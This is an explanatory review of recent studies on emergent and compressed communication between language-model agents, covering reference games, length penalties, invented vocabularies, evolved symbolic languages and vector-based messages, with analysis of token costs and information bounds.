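Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents play a game that psychologists have long used with people. One player describes an abstract shape, the other finds it on a board of 20, and the same shapes recur. In recordings of 42 human pairs, people soon replaced long descriptions with short labels, and late in a session they used about 30% as many content words as at the start. The GPT-5 pairs still used about 90% as many. They wrote around 59 tokens per turn, compared with 7 for people, and succeeded slightly less often (95% of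 rounds against 99.8%).

Neither the people nor the agents were told to be brief. Each extra word still takes people time and effort, but the model has no such pressure to be brief, as in the signalling games without a length penalty. The agents also had fewer chances to shorten their descriptions. They described the same shape 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people, because a session ended as soon as an agent gave away the shape's label. But people were already shortening their descriptions by the second mention.

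Training can add the missing incentive to be brief. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, a sender wrote four descriptions of the same picture at each turn, and a receiver used each one to guess the picture. Training then favoured the shortest description that worked over every longer or unsuccessful one. When the trained sender played with people, its descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter over the game and its success rate rose by about 15%. By the fourth description of a photograph, people also responded 52% faster. A sender trained only for success lengthened its messages by 7% over the game.

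A length penalty can change grammar too. The models in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) went through reinforcement learning with a penalty on length and no instruction to write densely. They came to prefer the shorter of two equivalent constructions, such as a clause without "that". In runs without a term that kept them close to the original model, they chose the shorter form more than 98% of the time. People keep or drop "that" depending on the context. A model that always drops it writes shorter sentences on average, but also omits the word where a reader needs it.

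### A new vocabulary for ten pictures

Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether a prompt alone is enough. The sender and receiver saw the same ten pictures in different orders, and the receiver had to pick out the one the sender described. The pictures were flags, everyday photographs or computer-generated scenes of simple objects. The researchers tested four models without training any of them.

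They first let the sender use ordinary language and limited the number of words. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| Limit | Flags | Photographs | Generated scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word: accuracy | 78% | 91% | 50% |
| 1 word: share of words that were new | 46% | 14% | 64% |
| 5 words: accuracy | 94% | 92% | 88% |
| 100 words: accuracy | 97% | 100% | 95% |

The models invented words unprompted almost only when limited to one word. With two words, GPT-4o almost stopped inventing them. Some of its inventions, such as "Surfdog", are compressed English that any reader can understand. Others, such as "blorple", are meaningless to a receiver without a definition. Inventing words also doesn't mean that the code works. Pixtral, the weakest of the four models, used invented words for three quarters of its one-word descriptions of flags, and the receiver then found the right flag 9% of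 the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

The researchers then told the sender to devise and use a concise language for the ten pictures. With messages of about ten characters, GPT-4o pairs identified 89% of the flags using the invented language, compared with 79% using ordinary language. The invented language also did better at every other length on flags and photographs. Its advantage was not consistent on the generated scenes, where each picture contains several objects and a short list of names often could not describe them all.

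Receivers that did not know about the new language did worse, by 10 to 15 percentage points on flags and 30 to 40 on generated scenes. In one round, the sender used "Redcross" for the Swiss flag, and its dictionary defined the word as a red background with a white cross. A receiver that read the word as English looked for a red cross and chose another flag. Outsiders may find such codes hard to read.

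The dictionaries explain much of the gain. They had about 9 to 13 entries, close to one name per picture, and naming one of ten pictures takes only 3.3 bits. Sender and receiver could have done as well with ten digits, once they agreed on which digit meant which picture. Most of the words go into reaching that agreement. One published dictionary has ten names and 100 words of definitions, and the message that uses it is a single word. Ordinary language reached 94% accuracy with five words and no dictionary. Each round used a new set of pictures, so the dictionary could not be reused to make up for its length. Carmeli and colleagues also counted words and characters, whereas providers charge for tokens. An invented word usually takes several tokens, while a common English word often takes one.

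These words still rely on English for their definitions. Capone (2026), in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, used symbols that have no meaning at the start. The sender sees worked examples of a rule for transforming a grid and sends a message in these symbols, and the receiver must apply the rule to a new grid. In a small pilot, Capone trained two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, and rewarded them only for success. In all eight runs, the sender's code collapsed towards a single message for every rule. Adding a reward for messages that depend on the examples, the reverse of a bottleneck penalty, gave an informative code in seven of eight cases. Even then, the receiver solved only 6 to 8% of new rules, compared with 1.3% in the control. Knowing English therefore doesn't seem to help a model much when it has to communicate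 in symbols that are not English.

### Selecting for correct answers and few tokens

Pei, Huang and Wang (2026), in *When LLMs Develop Languages*, used selection in place of a single prompt. Their procedure evolves a pool of symbolic languages without changing the model's weights:

1. The model reads worked examples and writes about 100 candidate languages. Each is a text of 500 to 2,000 tokens with a list of symbols, a simple grammar and rules of use.
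2. The model answers new training questions in each language, and the procedure records which answers are right and how many tokens each one takes.
3. The procedure keeps the correct answers that used the fewest tokens. The model sees them with the languages that produced them, and rewrites or recombines those languages. The best languages survive unchanged.
4. After five generations, the model also acts as a router. It reads a one-line summary of each language, with its accuracy and typical length, and picks one language for an easy question or several for a hard one.

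Pei and colleagues describe this as communication among agents, but each "agent" is another run of the same model, and most of the text is the model's own reasoning. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy and the average number of tokens it wrote. The middle column gives results for Sketch-of-Thought, an earlier method that prompts the model to reason in terse sketches designed by people.

| Questions | Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | Terse prompt | Evolved languages |
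|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 60.2%, 276 | 58.5%, 118 | 60.4%, 96 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 49.1%, 1,085 | 45.2%, 228 | 47.7%, 228 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 87.2%, 878 | 81.3%, 294 | 86.8%, 257 |
| Harder competition mathematics (AIME) | 46.1%, 4,234 | 38.0%, 2,637 | 43.7%, 2,361 |

Pei and colleagues summarise the token saving as three- to sixfold, but for this model it ranges from 1.8-fold on AIME to 4.8-fold on GPQA. The terse prompt already achieves most of the saving. On MATH, the prompt saves 584 tokens and the evolved languages save 621. Selection mainly improves accuracy, since the evolved languages recover nearly all of the six points that the terse prompt loses.

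These counts cover only the tokens the model writes. The model also has to read the language, which can be longer than the reasoning it replaces. Reading it adds little time. On the researchers' graphics card, reading 1,024 tokens took 148 milliseconds, about as long as writing 12. Whether the method saves money depends on the provider's prices. On MMLU-Pro, the evolved languages save 180 written tokens per question, so a 1,000-token language saves money only if reading a token costs less than 18% as much as writing one. Many providers charge less for text they have already stored from earlier requests. Assuming such a discount, Pei and colleagues estimate a total cost equivalent to 121 written tokens, compared with 331 for ordinary reasoning. Evolving the pool also takes several days on eight graphics cards, so the method suits services that answer many similar questions.

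A language often works best for the model that devised it. Qwen3-8B scored 47.7% on GPQA with its own languages and 42.1% with those of the smaller Qwen3-4B. But the larger Qwen3-32B lost no accuracy on MATH when it used Qwen3-8B's languages, and it wrote 206 tokens instead of 845.

### A lower bound on token cost

Pei and colleagues also derive a minimum number of tokens for any symbolic language. Let Y be the right answer to a question x, A the number of possible answers, δ the error rate the user will accept, and h(δ) the entropy of an event with probability δ. Then

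average tokens ≥ [H(Y|x) − h(δ) − δ log₂(A − 1)] / κ,

where κ is the most information about the answer that a single token can reveal. The top line is Fano's inequality, solved for the information needed instead of the error rate. Suppose that a receiver must learn which of 1,000 equally likely parts to fetch and may be wrong 10% of the time. It needs 9.97 − 0.47 − 1.00 = 8.5 bits. If no token can reveal more than 2 bits about the part, the message needs more than four tokens on average. A better language raises κ and lowers the minimum.

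The bound assumes a sender that knows something the receiver doesn't, so it does not fit the experiments, in which the model works from the question alone. A mathematics problem determines its answer, so H(Y|x) is zero and the minimum is zero tokens. Even if the right answer were uncertain, a model that sees only the question could not add information about the answer by writing more. The model writes reasoning tokens because it needs steps to compute the answer, and entropy does not measure computation. This would also explain why the languages save least on AIME, where the problems need the most steps.

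Pei and colleagues interpret the token savings as evidence that the evolved languages raise κ. The savings would look the same if the languages only removed words that the model did not need for its computation. Separating the two explanations would require measuring κ in a task where one model has facts that another lacks.

### Reformatted text and messages made of vectors

The simplest way to shorten messages is to ask for a compact format, such as JSON (a standard notation for structured data) or code. *HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with messages made up mostly of vectors, the lists of numbers that a language model computes internally before it picks a word. Three copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with a billion parameters, debated multiple-choice questions over two turns. The table shows accuracy averaged over eight question sets.

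| Messages | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language | 49.5% | 1,247 | 13.2 |
| Structured formats such as JSON (AutoForm) | 49.9% | 1,718 | 18.2 |
| Rules of communication found by selection (EcoLANG) | 48.8% | 960 | 10.0 |
| Text, after training | 58.4% | 505 | 5.5 |
| Vectors with a short text, after training | 57.8% | 72 | 1.5 |
| Vectors alone until the last turn, after training | 56.2% | 57 | 0.7 |

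Structured formats made the messages 38% longer, presumably because brackets and field names also take tokens. Selection saved 23%, far less than Pei and colleagues achieved. A model this small may not follow elaborate rules, and larger models could do better with both methods.

In HyLaT, each message has six vectors followed by a short text with the answer. The model produces a vector by feeding its last internal state back in as the next input, without choosing a word. Training runs the model twice on each example, once with vectors and once with a written explanation. One term in the loss compares the activations just before the answer in the two runs and pulls those from the vector run towards those from the written run. This trains the model to use the vectors in place of the explanation. In a second stage, several agents train together and learn to interpret each other's vectors. Without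 this stage, accuracy fell to 43.6%.

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from training on examples, since the agents trained on text scored slightly higher than those using vectors. Training on text also cut the token count by 60%, to 505, and the vectors then cut it to 72. When Mou and colleagues made the finished HyLaT model write text instead, it used 639 tokens and scored 56.9%, so the vectors replaced several hundred tokens with no loss of accuracy.

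### What does rate mean when vectors replace tokens?

The figure of 72 tokens is 12 per message, which fits a count of one token for each vector and about six for the text and markers. But a vector in Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 numbers, which take 32,768 bits at 16 bits each, while a token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 carries at most 17 bits. The 36 vectors exchanged per question therefore take about 1.2 million bits, compared with about 21,000 for the whole debate in ordinary language. The vector messages are 17 times shorter in tokens but more than 50 times longer in transmitted bits.

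The useful information in the vectors is probably a small part of this. Accuracy stayed stable when Mou and colleagues added moderate random noise to every vector, and two directions accounted for 70.5% of the variation among the vectors. Rounding the vectors coarsely would probably allow them to be sent in far fewer bits, as with the continuous messages in multi-agent reinforcement learning. Mou and colleagues do not report the mutual information or a rounded size, so HyLaT's distance from a rate-distortion limit is unknown.

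*Beyond tokens* (2026) gives two reasons to prefer vectors to text. Choosing a token discards information in the model's internal state, such as the alternatives and their probabilities. Text also requires the receiver to process each token after the sender writes it, which takes about the same number of operations again. This processing adds relatively little time, because a model reads many tokens in parallel but writes them one at a time. In the timings by Pei and colleagues, writing a token takes about 80 times as long as reading one. Vectors therefore save time mainly by reducing the number of steps the sender takes.

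The right measure therefore depends on what is scarce. For agents on the same machine, the number of steps matters and the number of bits hardly does. Agents that communicate over a slow network are better off with text. Agents that communicate through a commercial service that accepts only text and bills by the token can't send vectors.

### Do frequent meanings get the short messages?

These studies all measure average length, and none tests whether frequent meanings get shorter messages than rare ones. Chaabouni and colleagues tested this by making some inputs far more common than others.

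| Study | Source of the pressure | What got shorter | Why it doesn't test frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmeli and colleagues | Prompt and length limit | Words and characters per message | The target is a random picture |
| Pei and colleagues | Selection | Tokens written per question | Only averages over each set of questions |
| *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* | Training | Words per description | Every picture comes up equally often |
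| *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* | Training | Grammatical constructions | Compares constructions, not meanings |
| Mou and colleagues | Training | Tokens per question | Every message has six vectors |

The third study comes closest, since a picture's description gets shorter each time the picture returns. But this comes from repetition within one conversation, and all the descriptions can shorten together if every picture returns equally often. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cut the output of reasoning models by more than 70% by training them with a limit on length. One version sets a tighter limit for easier questions, which ties length to difficulty, and an easy question may be rare. *"Genlangs" and Zipf's Law* (Diamond, 2023) found that languages invented by GPT-4 closely follow Zipf's law, but this law relates a word's frequency to its rank, not to its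 length.

Input frequency would have little effect on message length if the agents shared a full dictionary, because a single token can distinguish about 100,000 meanings. For the 1,000 inputs in the signalling game, an optimal code with that many symbols would average about 1.9 tokens, including the end marker, and a constant-length code would need 2.

How often each picture appears would matter for the dictionary. In the flag example, an entry takes about 11 words for the name and its definition, and the name then replaces a description of about five words. Each use saves about four words, so the entry reduces the total length from the third use. A sender that minimised the combined length of the dictionary and the messages would therefore name the common pictures and describe the rare ones in full, which would produce the law of abbreviation. To test for this, researchers could repeat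 the picture game with a fixed set of pictures, make some much more common than others, and count the tokens in both the dictionary and the messages. The permutation test from the signalling games would then show whether the short names went to the common pictures.
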